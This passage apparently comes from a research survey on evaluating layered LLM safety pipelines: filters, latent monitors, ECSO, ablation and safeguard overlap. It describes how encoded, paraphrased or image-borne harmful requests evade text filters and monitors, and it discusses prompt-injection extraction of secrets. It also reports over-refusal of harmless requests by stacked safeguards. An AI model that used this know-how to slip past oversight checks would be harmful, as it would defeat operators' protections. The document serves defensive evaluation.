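Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) report much less encouraging results from a larger test in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, which covered 15 models and used reworded requests. They confirmed that the two positions carry different information. But at the last word of the request, Latent Guard caught 23% of harmful requests, while the models' own refusals caught 32% with the same number of false alarms. A classifier that only counts words and word pairs also separated harmful from harmless requests better than Latent Guard did. So the activations at this position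 may reflect alarming words as much as any deeper judgment about the request.

At the end of the prompt, the detector caught 44%, but it mostly reflected the model's own decision to refuse. Some of its apparent advantage also came from the study's use of stock phrases to identify refusals. In a sample of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial answers or refusals in different words. Showing that a model recognized a harmful request and answered it anyway therefore requires first checking that it did answer.

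Training experiments offer some evidence that the two faults need different repairs. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models so that the harmfulness and refusal patterns would appear together. The attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 47% to 6% for harmful requests that another model had reworded, but only from 35% to 29% for requests disguised as programming tasks. Before this training, the model's activations for the programming disguise had shown little sign of either pattern, so the training had little to connect.

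Ordinary training on preferred answers did better against the programming disguise, reducing attack success to about 16%. But the model then refused 49% of the harmless requests in one test, up from 11%. It may have become more cautious overall without getting better at recognizing the disguise. Chua and colleagues' own method also reduced attack success more on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, from 69% to 24%. A larger model may recognize more of these requests, which could make the training more effective, although they did not test that explanation.

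### Detectors inside the main model

A detector that reads the main model's activations has an advantage over a separate filter because it can use whatever the model has decoded. Hu and colleagues built one called SALO, which looks for patterns across several layers and many positions in the request. Against three kinds of attack on three models, it detected 85% to 100% of harmful requests while flagging 10% of harmless ones. They warn that SALO depends on the model recognizing the harm, so it may miss a Base64 request that the model cannot decode. They recommend decoding requests first or adding a separate filter.

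When a filter misses a request that the model cannot decode, it usually does no harm, because the model cannot answer the request either. The programming disguise is more worrying because Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests that used it, so the model must have understood many of them. Yet its activations at the end of these requests looked much like those for harmless ones. Chua and colleagues found somewhat stronger signs of harm once the model had begun to write its answer. A detector that checked only the request could therefore have missed the harm, and a tester who relied on it might have wrongly concluded that the model had not understood the request.

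## Who produced the refusal, the filter or the model?

Whoever runs the pipeline can find out whether the filter or the model refused a request much more easily than they can look for the request's content inside the filter, which requires access to the filter's activations. A request that the input filter blocks never reaches the model, so the model can't also refuse it. A fixed message replaces the answer to a blocked request, so the operator can count the blocks by searching the stored answers for that exact text. If there is no output filter, every other refusal came from the model.

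Zhang and colleagues used this method in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (August 2026). They searched for the whole message because a looser search might also have picked up refusals that the model wrote in similar words. A judge model then counted the refusals among the remaining answers. When it rated the same answers again, its count changed by at most one point. The method needs only stored answers, so it also works on old tests.

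The filter's share is the part of all refusals that came from the filter:

filter's share = filter blocks ÷ (filter blocks + model refusals)

The filter's share of refusals does not measure how much harm it prevented. In one plain-text test, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests, so its share was 100% regardless of the model behind it. Without WildGuard, InternVL3-8B gave harmful answers to 5 of the requests and Pixtral-12B to 45. WildGuard therefore prevented nine times as many harmful answers with Pixtral as with InternVL3, even though its share was the same.

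### One filter, three shares

Zhang and colleagues put WildGuard in front of these two models, which both accept images, and varied what the filter received. In the first setting, the harmful request arrived as a picture of plainly written text, and WildGuard received only a fixed placeholder. In the other two, the request arrived as text, encoded either as a programming task or in formal logic. WildGuard received the encoded text in the second setting, but in the third the test software gave it the plain request that the encoding was supposed to hide. Each test used 100 requests.

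| What WildGuard received | Filter blocks | Model refusals | Filter's share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in a picture | 0 | 91 (InternVL3), 36 (Pixtral) | 0% | 7% (InternVL3), 59% (Pixtral) |
| The encoded request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | 25–48% |
| The plain request behind the encoded one | 98 | about 1 | 99% | 1% |

The third setting can't occur in a real product, because an operator who already had the plain request would have nothing to decode. But a paper that named only the filter, the models and the test requests would describe all three settings identically, and readers would probably assume that the attack success rate fell to 1% because of a better filter.

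The models' refusals fall from about 40 in the second setting to about 1 in the third only because WildGuard let just two requests through.

According to Zhang's team, WildGuard produced a minority of the refusals when it received what an attacker would send. That is true for the formal-logic encoding, but for the programming encoding it depends on what counts as a refusal. With InternVL3, WildGuard blocked 28 requests and the model cleanly refused 21. Another 13 answers contained both a refusal and something harmful, 35 were harmful with no refusal, and 3 were neither. WildGuard's share of the refusals is 45% if the 13 mixed answers are counted as refusals and 57% if they aren't. The figures for Pixtral are almost the same.

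Mixed answers also make it unreliable to calculate one category by subtracting the others from the total. In 4 of 20 tests, subtraction would have given a negative number of answers that were neither refusals nor harmful.

The researchers devised the analysis after collecting their first results, which makes it easier to mistake luck for a pattern. They then registered their predictions and checked them against 20 sets of results they had not yet examined, and the predictions held. A full repeat of the encoded tests gave nearly the same counts.

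### A plain request in a picture

The share was 0% because WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 accept only text, and the test software removed the picture before calling them. In a separate test with the model Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers sent 100 harmful requests as ordinary text and then as pictures of the same words, with no encoding that could have confused a filter. WildGuard blocked all 100 text requests and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, but neither blocked any of the pictures. GuardReasoner-VL, a filter that also accepts images, blocked 99 both times.

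A filter that misses 100 harmful requests in a row might be unable to read them or might just be bad at classifying them. To check which, the researchers sent 200 harmless requests as a control, in the same two ways. Half came from a set of harmless requests that filters often mistake for harmful ones. The table shows how many out of 100 requests of each kind the filters blocked.

| Filter and form of the request | Harmful | Difficult harmless | Ordinary harmless |
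|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard, picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3, text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3, picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, picture | 99 | 81 | 11 |

The two text filters passed all 300 pictures because they received the same text every time. An inaccurate filter would have blocked some, rightly or wrongly.

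The control can't rule out that a filter read each picture correctly but its verdicts never reached the orchestration layer. Such a filter would also seem to block nothing. Zhang's team could rule this out because they ran the filters themselves and knew the filters received no pictures. They don't claim to be able to distinguish the two cases when another company runs the filter and they can't inspect it.

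The effect of a filter failure depends on the model behind the filter. With WildGuard in place, switching from text to pictures raised Pixtral's attack success rate from 0% to 59%, but InternVL3's only from 0% to 7%. Comparing encodings on InternVL3 would have shown only a small increase in harmful answers, even though the filter had stopped working altogether.

GuardReasoner-VL closed the gap, reducing Pixtral's attack success rate on pictures from 60% to 2%. It didn't mistakenly block pictures much more often than text, so covering pictures did not make it noticeably less accurate. But it blocked 81 of 100 difficult harmless requests, which would be a serious problem for a product whose users often ask about sensitive subjects.

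### A picture that triggered a second check

A defense can also depend on a routing rule that has nothing to do with whether a request is harmful. ECSO, an earlier defense for models that accept images, has no separate filter. Instead, the protected model checks its own work:

1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. The model judges whether its answer is harmful. If it judges the answer safe, the user receives it.
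3. Otherwise, the model describes the attached image in words.
4. The model answers again, using the description in place of the image and following an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

If a request has no image, ECSO skips steps 2 to 4 and returns the first answer.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, harmful requests encoded as programming tasks had an attack success rate of 69% with no defense and 68% with ECSO. The requests had no image, so ECSO did nothing, and all 100 answers were the same with and without it, character for character. The one-point difference came from the judge, which scored 7 of the identical pairs differently.

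With ECSO, attaching a picture containing a typed sentence about a mountain landscape reduced the attack success rate to 5%. Without ECSO, the rate with that picture was 64%, so the picture had little effect on the model alone. The picture's content hardly mattered, since a blank white image and a line drawing each gave 8% with ECSO. At least 88 of the 100 requests must have gone on to steps 3 and 4, because only 12 final answers matched those the model gave without ECSO.

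The orchestration layer starts the second half of ECSO only if there is an image. The picture merely met that condition, so the fall from 68% to 5% does not mean that the system found something suspicious in it. The user decides whether to attach an image, and so decides whether the second half runs.

### When a defense reads what the attacker hid

Most of that fall to 5% was also an artifact of the test. In steps 2, 3 and 4, ECSO inserts the user's request into its instructions to the model. The test software inserted the plain request, although the attacker had sent only the encoded one. ECSO therefore received information that it would not have in a real product.

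When the researchers inserted the encoded request, attaching the picture lowered the attack success rate by 3 points rather than 63. With 100 requests, a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. They had collected the two results on different days, so they later repeated both conditions together. The effect with the encoded request was then 11 points, which could still be due to chance, while the effect with the plain request was about as large as before.

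The inflation was not universal. In three of seven combinations of model and encoding, ECSO had a clear benefit of 15 to 27 points even when it received only the encoded request. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the formal-logic encoding, giving ECSO the plain request brought no further gain.

To see whether other defenses have the same problem, Zhang and colleagues tested ECSO, WildGuard and SemanticSmooth on InternVL3 and Pixtral. SemanticSmooth rewrites a request several times, collects an answer to each version and picks one by vote. The table gives attack success rates for InternVL3 with the programming encoding.

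| Defense | No defense | Defense reads the encoded request | Defense reads the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 57% | 48% | 1% |
| ECSO, with the unrelated picture | 50% | 48% | 12% |
| SemanticSmooth | 57% | 2% | 3% |

In all the tests on the two models, using the plain request improved WildGuard's result by 24 to 47 points and ECSO's by 12 to 36. It made no clear difference to SemanticSmooth, which used the plain request only in the vote, after the model had written every candidate answer from the encoded version. SemanticSmooth worked very well against this encoding with or without the plain request, but against formal logic it left the attack success rate at 30% or more.

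Before looking inside ECSO, the researchers registered a prediction that step 2 would explain most of the inflation, because that is where ECSO decides whether an answer is harmful. They tested this by giving the plain request to one step at a time and the encoded request to the others. The prediction was wrong. Giving the plain request to step 2 raised or lowered the attack success rate by 3 or 4 points, and giving it to step 3 had no clear effect either. With the programming encoding, giving it to step 4 lowered the rate by 18 points on InternVL3 and 26 on Pixtral. With formal logic, where the total inflation was smaller, no single step made a clear difference.

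In step 4 the model writes a new answer. If that step contains the plain request, the model responds to a plainly worded harmful request and an instruction to be harmless, instead of the encoded attack. InternVL3 refuses nearly all plainly worded harmful requests without any defense, so much of the improvement in its score probably came from its own refusal of a request that the attacker had not sent. Pixtral refuses few such requests by itself, so the added instruction may have mattered more for that model.

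This mistake is easy to make without noticing. ECSO's reference code takes the request from the same field at every step, so it cannot distinguish what an attacker sent from the benchmark's original wording. The researchers examined four other test programs and a widely used benchmark. They found that some of them save requests in a way that creates a similar risk, but they found no other published results inflated by it.

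An encoding comparison with this flaw would hide the filter's failure. WildGuard would seem to block 98 of 100 encoded requests when it blocks only about 30, and the tester would conclude that the encoding had no effect on the filter.

### Stage rates and final outcomes

Other studies break down their results differently, which changes what they can attribute to the filter or the model. In December 2025, Xin and colleagues evaluated whole pipelines using 417 harmful requests, ten attack methods, seven models and six filters. They found that nearly every attack was detected by at least one filter. In most tests, OpenAI's o3, a general model they used as a filter, let fewer than 5% of attacks past both its input and output checks.

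Requiring only that at least one of six filters flag an attack is a generous standard, because a product usually runs only one or two. One of the six, PromptGuard, flagged nearly all the attacks but also every harmless request. The result doesn't depend on PromptGuard alone, since o3 wrongly flagged only 14% of harmless requests. Those requests were in plain text, though, so we don't know how many o3 would have flagged if they had been disguised like the attacks.

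In the study, when one attack hid requests to GPT-4o inside program code, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged only 10% of the requests but 59% of the answers. The 59% is a share of all the answers, including those to requests that an input filter would have blocked, so it is not the rate that an output filter would have in a working product.

The study can't show how much the model contributed to the refusals, because it has no category for model refusals. It counts a request as having passed if the filter flagged neither the request nor the answer, even if the model refused. One attack never got a harmful answer from Qwen2.5, yet 27% of its requests passed OpenAI's filter. Qwen2.5 must have refused those requests or written something harmless, but the results don't distinguish the two.

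*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (November 2026) assigns each request exactly one final outcome. It compares the model alone, the model with an input filter, and the tiered design in which Jev also checks some answers. The table shows the outcomes for 720 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones.

| Final outcome | Model alone | With input filter | Tiered design |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests** | | | |
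| Jev blocks the request | – | 698 | 661 |
| Model refuses | 193 | 5 | 12 |
| Jev blocks the answer | – | – | 7 |
| User receives an answer | 527 | 17 | 40 |
| **Harmless requests** | | | |
| Jev blocks the request | – | 24 | 1 |
| Model refuses | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Jev blocks the answer | – | – | 6 |
| User receives an answer | 247 | 223 | 240 |

With the input filter, Jev, in place, the model's refusals of harmful requests fell from 193 to 5. The model itself had not changed, since the researchers stored one answer to each request and reused it in all three designs. Jev blocked 188 requests that the model would have refused anyway, and because Jev acts first, the table counts them as Jev's.

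Jev therefore accounted for 99% of the refusals, but only 510 of its 698 blocks (73%) changed whether the user received an answer. Measuring that change requires results for the system without the filter, which this study had.

The table also shows that with the simple input filter, Jev caused 24 of the 27 refusals of harmless requests. In the tiered design, the check on answers caused 6 of 10. An operator who wanted fewer mistaken refusals would adjust a different check in each design.

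But an answer that reached the user was not necessarily harmful. The researchers identified refusals by searching for 14 phrases and treated nearly everything else as an answer. One of them read 40 of the model's answers to harmful requests and found harmful material in 34. The search also wrongly recorded at least one ordinary reply as a refusal, in response to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

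The Jev study used no encoded requests, but a tester could make the same table for plain and encoded versions. The table would show whether encoding changed the number of filter blocks, model refusals or answers, but not why a filter let a request through.

### What an outsider can tell

An outside tester has no record of which parts of a product ran and may not know the wording of a filter's fixed message. Even so, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) separated filter blocks from model refusals in *Behind the Refusal* with an average F1 score of 98%, where 100% would mean no missed blocks and no false ones. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which other researchers identified or reconstructed specific filters from outside.

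Developers who use a model through a company's API don't run the company's filters, but they have an advantage over ordinary users because the API response often includes the reason an answer stopped. Anthropic's API, for example, uses the code "refusal" only when a classifier refuses, and returns the model's own refusals as ordinary text. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the code usually comes with a category, such as cybersecurity or biology, which is left empty if the refusal doesn't match any named area.

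*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's site, differs from the documentation on the model's own refusals. It states that classifier blocks and model refusals both return the "refusal" code, and that the category identifies the classifier. The documentation is probably the better source now, because the guide dates from June and the documentation covers later models. If the guide is right for some models, a refusal with no category could have come from either the filter or the model, so it would be safest to count such refusals separately.

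Other companies report blocks and refusals differently. Google reports a blocked request and a blocked answer in different fields, so a developer can see whether the filter acted before or after the model. Anthropic uses one code for both, although a refusal that arrives partway through an answer must have come after the model started writing. OpenAI uses the code "content_filter" when its filters have removed content, and has a separate message field for refusals.

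Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes the most useful setting for this purpose, in which the filter returns its verdict but does not block anything. Customers can then see both the filter's verdict and the model's answer to the same request, even when the filter would normally have blocked it. Microsoft has good reason to limit the setting to customers with special approval, because a product that uses it has no working filter unless the developer acts on the verdicts.

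A stop code shows why an answer stopped, but most failures that matter are harmful answers that weren't stopped. For these, even a careful developer can't tell from the code what text the filter received or how close the filter came to blocking it. Users of a finished app may never see the codes, because the app's developer decides what message to display.

Automatic retries can also confuse an encoding comparison. When a classifier declines a request, Anthropic's API can retry it on a second model if the developer has asked for this. Suppose a classifier declines a plain request to Claude Fable 5, and Claude Opus 4.8 then answers it. If the classifier misses the encoded version, Fable 5 answers it. A tester who compares the two answers is comparing different models as well as different forms of the request.

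The response includes the name of the model that answered, so developers can avoid this mistake. But for about an hour, the API may send later messages in the same conversation directly to the second model without marking a switch. Developers then have to check the usage record to see which models ran.

### Disclosure and attackers

Knowing why an answer stopped helps attackers too. Hackett and Garraghan point out that methods for getting past a filter can differ substantially from methods for getting past a model's safety training. An attacker who knows which part refused can stop trying the wrong kind of method. If the system also reports a policy category, the attacker learns what subject the classifier detected.

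Anthropic discloses the category of a refusal but charges for some requests that a classifier blocks before any output, in order to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". The charge applies to refusals about biology, the development of competing AI models, and requests for the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic chose these categories because it measures few false alarms in them, so it rarely charges honest customers. Cybersecurity refusals that come before any output remain free. The policy is recent. In June, Bricken and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not charge for any request blocked before output.

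Hiding the codes would probably inconvenience honest developers more than determined attackers. Developers need the codes to handle refusals properly, and an attacker with enough time can largely tell blocks from refusals without them. There is a stronger case for hiding details such as a filter's scores and thresholds, because an attacker could use them to tell whether each attempt had come closer to success.

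Companies can also give such details to a few outside evaluators without publishing them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations, each with an agreed scope. If the access includes filter logs, these evaluators could count blocks and refusals exactly for both plain and encoded requests. They could also detect an inflated read in a company's own tests by checking what text each filter had received. Both companies can remove some confidential information from what the evaluators publish. The evaluators may still be able to report the filter's share, since a total for each part reveals much less to an attacker than a verdict on each request.

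## What is learned by removing or replacing a component?

Zhang and colleagues calculate the filter's share, but that figure doesn't show what would have happened without the filter. The researchers who tested Jev could find this out because they also ran the model alone. Anyone who controls a pipeline can make this kind of comparison by keeping the requests the same and changing one component, whereas an encoding comparison changes the requests.

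Changing a component is the more direct method, but the difference between two runs may not be due to that component alone. Switching off a filter, for example, can also change what the orchestration layer does.

### Four ways to change a component

In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, İpek Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Edip Gümüş distinguish four experiments that researchers all call "ablation":

- Deletion switches the component off. The result reflects the component together with everything that exists only because of it, such as the rule that selects its inputs.
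- Substitution keeps the component in place but overwrites all its verdicts with the same one, for example "harmful". The result reflects only the influence of the verdicts.
- Repair corrects a known fault in the component and shows whether the system improves when the component does.
- Transplant installs a different component that has done well in separate tests. It shows whether the system could make use of a better one.

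Removing a component means deciding what happens to the inputs it used to handle. Suppose a chatbot sends only doubtful requests to a second, slower filter. If the operator switches that filter off, the chatbot could answer all the doubtful requests, refuse them all or apply some fallback rule, and the measured effect may depend more on this choice than on the filter. Replacing the filter avoids the choice, because the chatbot still sends doubtful requests to the second filter and treats the verdict as it always does.

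Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have a similar problem. Li and Janson (2024), cited by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, found that setting the output of part of a network to zero exaggerates that part's importance. They instead replace the output with the constant that reduces the network's performance least.

### The arbitrator in BARBICAN

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tried all four experiments on BARBICAN, a gateway that their research group built. It looks for prompt injection, text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. According to the documentation, BARBICAN has four tiers. The first searches for known attack patterns, the second scores a prompt by comparing its meaning with categories of attack, and the third sets two thresholds. Prompts that score between the thresholds go to the fourth tier, a small neural classifier called the arbitrator.

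The test set contained 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. BARBICAN caught 80.7% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 4.2% of the harmless prompts. The arbitrator received 7,453 prompts and classified 1,342 of them as benign. BARBICAN released only 12 of those 1,342, because it blocks every doubtful prompt unless a further rule releases it.

| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
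| Deletion: its prompts count as allowed | 674 |
| Deletion: its prompts stay unresolved | 135 |
| Deletion: the gateway's own fallback applies | 12 |
| Substitution: every verdict is "malicious" | 12 |
| Substitution: every verdict is "benign" | 140 |
| Repair of a software fault | 55 |
| Transplant of a stronger classifier | 16 |

A conventional ablation of this gateway would report the largest estimate of the arbitrator's contribution, more than five percentage points of the share of attacks caught. Much of that estimate depends on how a later check treats allowed prompts, which has nothing to do with how well the arbitrator classifies. With the arbitrator off, the gateway marked all 7,453 prompts as allowed. The later check blocked 6,767 of them again, and 686 got through, 674 more than before. The share of attacks caught fell to 75.3%.

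When every arbitrator verdict was replaced with "malicious", BARBICAN also blocked the 12 prompts it had originally released. All 12 were attacks, so a constant did slightly better than the classifier. When every verdict was replaced with "benign", BARBICAN released another 140 prompts, all of them attacks. The arbitrator's verdict therefore changed the outcome for 152 prompts, or 0.6% of the total.

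Repairing the arbitrator made the gateway slightly worse. The software had been preparing text for it with a setting meant for another kind of model, which put "unknown" markers between the words. Correcting the setting raised the arbitrator's AUROC from 0.39, which is worse than guessing, to 0.86, but the arbitrator also returned "benign" about twice as often. Because 96.8% of what earlier tiers sent it were attacks, most of its "benign" verdicts were wrong, and BARBICAN released 53 prompts instead of 12.

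The transplant used Prompt Guard 2, a public classifier. It correctly recognized 202 harmless prompts among those the arbitrator received, but the gateway released none of them. Placed in the second tier, which helps decide what reaches the arbitrator, the same classifier changed 1,015 decisions and reduced both missed attacks and false alarms. On a separate set of real prompts, this placement raised the share of attacks caught from 31% to 45%. Prompt Guard 2 by itself caught 78% of those attacks, with slightly fewer false alarms than the original gateway, so putting it inside the gateway lost much of its ability to detect attacks.

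These results come from one system, and the project's own generator produced about four-fifths of the 25,000 prompts. The main contrast is still hard to dismiss, because the researchers ran every prompt through the live gateway and first reproduced its recorded results exactly.

### How much a stage can change

The 152 prompts are an example of a general limit. Let B be the set of requests that reach a stage, and let A be the part of B that the system would release if the stage returned "benign". Everything in B outside A ends in a block whatever the verdict, so two versions of the stage can produce different outcomes only for requests in A:

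decisions changed ≤ |A|

gain over a constant "malicious" ≤ |A_benign|

Here |A| is the number of requests in A, A_benign is the harmless part of A, and the gain is the number of extra correct decisions. In BARBICAN, |A| was 152 and |A_benign| was zero, so even a perfect classifier could not have beaten the constant. B contained 237 harmless prompts, but the release rule kept all of them blocked. A developer can find these numbers by running the system twice, once normally and once with every verdict fixed to "benign".

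The limit is exact only if the release rule uses nothing from the classifier beyond its verdict of "malicious" or "benign", decisions outside B do not depend on the stage, and one request does not affect how the system handles the next.

Some stages have more influence. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a pipeline of public classifiers in which 48% of the requests reaching the second classifier were attacks. The set A contained 2,009 requests, of which 1,231 were harmless. The second classifier made 972 more correct decisions than always answering "malicious" would have, and 519 more than always answering "benign". Deletion and substitution gave similar figures. When the researchers changed the thresholds so that at least 97% of the requests reaching the second classifier were attacks, no classifier could have gained more than 80 correct decisions in 3,000.

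SafeHarness, a defense from another group, has a stage that consults a language model only after a text pattern has matched. The match has already raised the system's warning flag, so this stage can't affect the flag. The model may still be useful because it rewrites the text the agent receives. But the developers' ablation removes the patterns and the model together, so it can't separate their contributions.

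The same limit applies to encoded requests. If the first filter treats ciphertext as harmless, a second filter that reviews only doubtful requests never receives it. Replacing the second filter with a better one would then make no difference, even if the pipeline handled the cipher badly.

Deletion is still the usual method. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 layered defenses against prompt injection, though not in a systematic review, and 16 had evaluations that measured components' contributions by removing or isolating them. None used a constant verdict or reported what share of a later stage's inputs were attacks, and only one fully stated what happened to the inputs of a deleted stage. The published figures may be accurate, but readers usually can't tell what "off" meant in the tests behind them.

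### Mutation analysis

Making a stage return constant verdicts also shows whether a benchmark can detect what that stage does. In software testing, mutation analysis means making altered copies of a program, called mutants, and checking whether any test gives a different result on a mutant than on the original. If none does, the tests may be too weak. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş treat the benchmark as the tests, and their mutants are copies of the pipeline in which one stage returns constant verdicts, random verdicts or its real verdicts shuffled among the requests.

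A benchmark may fail to distinguish the real stage from random verdicts because those verdicts hardly affect the output, or because the stage is no better than chance. The result points to a weak benchmark only if neither is true. The size of A and the classifier's accuracy on its own inputs help separate these explanations.

The researchers turned this into an automatic check that developers can run when they change their code. They tested it on 42 settings of the simulated pipeline, using faults they had introduced. One fault stopped the release rule from releasing anything on a "benign" verdict. The check detected this fault at all 42 settings, while comparing overall results with those of the previous version detected it at 20. Monitoring the classifier's accuracy never detected it, because the classifier had not changed. Monitoring did better on a fault in the classifier itself. When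 the researchers reversed the classifier's scores, monitoring detected the fault at 36 settings and the new check at 31.

BARBICAN's history shows how a change elsewhere in the pipeline can hide a fault. In an early version, the arbitrator's verdict could release 3,309 harmless prompts. When the text-preparation fault appeared, the share of harmless prompts that BARBICAN blocked rose from 43% to 65%, a rise that would have been obvious in the overall results. After the developers removed test prompts from a store of remembered attacks, no harmless prompt depended on the arbitrator, and the same fault hardly showed in the overall results. The researchers ran all the old versions with the current classifier, so this is a reconstruction, not a record of what the developers saw at the time.

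### Changing the requests and the pipeline together

Sending plain and altered requests to several versions of a pipeline combines an encoding comparison with a component experiment. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, did this in June with 60 attack prompts and 300 paraphrases. The table shows the share that each version blocked. The pattern filter matches well-known attack phrases, and the placeholder is a simple program that stands in for a model.

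| Version of the pipeline | Original prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder, no defenses | 0% | 0% |
| Placeholder, pattern filter only | 10% | 2% |
| Placeholder, usage limits only | 0% | 0% |
| Placeholder, all defenses | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all defenses | 10% | 2% |

The last row alone would not show whether paraphrasing had affected the filter or Gemini. The second row includes no model and shows the same drop, so the filter's failure to match the new wording is enough to explain the drop in the last row. The counts are small, since 10% is 6 prompts and 2% is 5.

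In July, *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (Maiorano, 2026) added a version with Gemini and the usage limits but no pattern filter, which is its only difference from the last row of the table. The new set of 45 prompts included 25 that Maiorano wrote to avoid the filter's patterns, some with encodings such as Base64 and ROT13. This version blocked none of them, the same result as the placeholder with no defenses, and Maiorano concluded that Gemini's safety training added no detectable protection by this measure.

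That result probably reflects how refusals were counted more than how Gemini behaved. Both studies detected refusals by searching for a fixed phrase, and in the June study that phrase came from the filter's message. Removing the filter also removes its message, so the count can fall to zero even if Gemini refuses in other words. When a judge model rated another set of rewritten prompts, it found refusals in 56% to 100% of cases, depending on the category. The judge was also Gemini and the prompts were different, so the true refusal rate for the original set is unknown. The July experiment also left out half of the combinations. Maiorano did not send the new prompts to the version with the filter on.

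Testing a complete set of combinations can identify the failed component when comparing encodings alone cannot. In the earlier example with 50 blunt and 50 veiled requests, a cipher stopped the filter from detecting harmful requests, and the model only seemed to become more cautious. If the operator fixes the filter's verdict to "safe", the model receives all 100 requests whether they are plain or enciphered, and refuses 60 each time. The cipher has therefore not changed how often the model refuses. With the filter working normally, the cipher reduces its blocks from 50 to none, so the cipher's effect was on the filter. The attack success rate never changes, so the operator has to count blocks and refusals as well.

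The way a tester sends requests can also distort the results. In Maiorano's first experiment, usage limits alone seemed to stop every jailbreak and every leak of the system's instructions. The limits included a cap of five requests per second, and the test software sent requests in bursts, so the server rejected many attacks without examining their content. The version with only usage limits had a block rate of 98% to 100% in an early measurement, but the rate fell to zero when Maiorano slowed the test down.

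### Harm that several parts could have stopped

Removing a component shows little about it if another component does the same job. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had another model try to extract them. They reported that none of 5,000 attacks leaked anything with all defenses in place, and that 23 of 5,000 did after they removed the output filter.

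The 23 leaks were minor. The scoring system gave 0.30 for each secret, 0.10 for the name of the assistant's persona and 0.05 for each longer phrase copied from the instructions. No leak scored more than 0.10, so none contained a secret. Without the output filter, the other defenses together still protected the secrets, although each had failed badly when tested alone. But the output filter alone leaked nothing, so removing all the other defenses from the full system made no difference to the result. An ablation that started from the full system would therefore show no benefit from those defenses, even though they kept the secrets safe when the filter was removed.

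The comparison has weaknesses. The attacking model adapted to the replies it received, so the two versions did not face the same attacks. The output filter searched answers for text copied from the instructions, and the scoring system searched for much the same thing. A secret written in a cipher would have passed the filter and probably would not have been scored as a leak, so the result of zero leaks is not evidence about encodings. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, a company whose tools the paper recommends.

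An invented example shows why it can be unclear how much a single component contributes. Two components, A and B, protect a model that answers everything it receives. In the first pipeline, A and B are filters that catch mostly the same requests. In the second, A decodes ciphertext and B classifies the decoded text, so neither blocks anything without the other. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each arrangement blocks.

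| Components in place | Two overlapping filters | Decoder and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 80 | 0 |
| B only | 80 | 0 |
| Both | 90 | 90 |

Together, the two overlapping filters block 90 attacks. Removing either one reduces that total by 10, so they seem to contribute 20 between them, but adding either one to an unprotected model blocks 80, which would make 160. With the decoder and the classifier, removing either one loses all 90 blocks, and adding either one alone gains none. Each of these numbers depends on which other components are present, so none of them measures the contribution of one component by itself.

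### Measuring overlap

The parts of a pipeline may fail on the same requests, although designers often infer from its structure that they will fail on different ones. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), the first and third layers use the same model to represent the meaning of text, and the second uses a reduced version of the first's list of attack patterns. Wording that gets past one layer may therefore get past another, even though the paper states that the three layers "are not redundant" because each addresses a different stage of an attack.

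Alotaibi and Ahmed show that overlap is also easy to measure wrongly. Their formula for two safeguards uses the correlation between misses on the same prompt. Many studies instead let an attacker tailor a prompt to each safeguard and record which harmful requests succeed. A request that succeeds against each safeguard separately may have needed two different prompts, each of which the other safeguard would have caught. Neither measurement gives the success rate against the whole pipeline, where a single prompt has to get past every part.

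They measured all three quantities for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, using 100 harmful requests and an automated search for wordings that worked. One safeguard, a separate guard model, blocked nearly everything. For the other six, requests that succeeded against one safeguard tended to succeed against another, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. Much of this overlap arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Two independent searches against the model with no safeguards correlated at 0.62, and adjusting for how easy each request was removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards.

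Two of the safeguards blocked none of the 800 prompts, so outcomes with and without them had a correlation of exactly 1. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend always testing the unprotected model on the same prompts. This can also reveal a safeguard that blocks many prompts but stops few successful attacks. On Llama-2, a more cautious model, a probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, yet outcomes with and without it correlated at 0.965, because hardly any of the blocked prompts would have succeeded.

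Overlap also depends on the attacker. The guard model let through 3% of attacks that combined stock sentences and 19% of attacks rewritten by another language model, although the second attacker made far fewer attempts.

Some effects appear only when the parts run together. The assembled stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests. Sixty of those had also been refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone. The other 23 refusals came from the combination, so an operator could not have traced them to a safeguard through individual tests.

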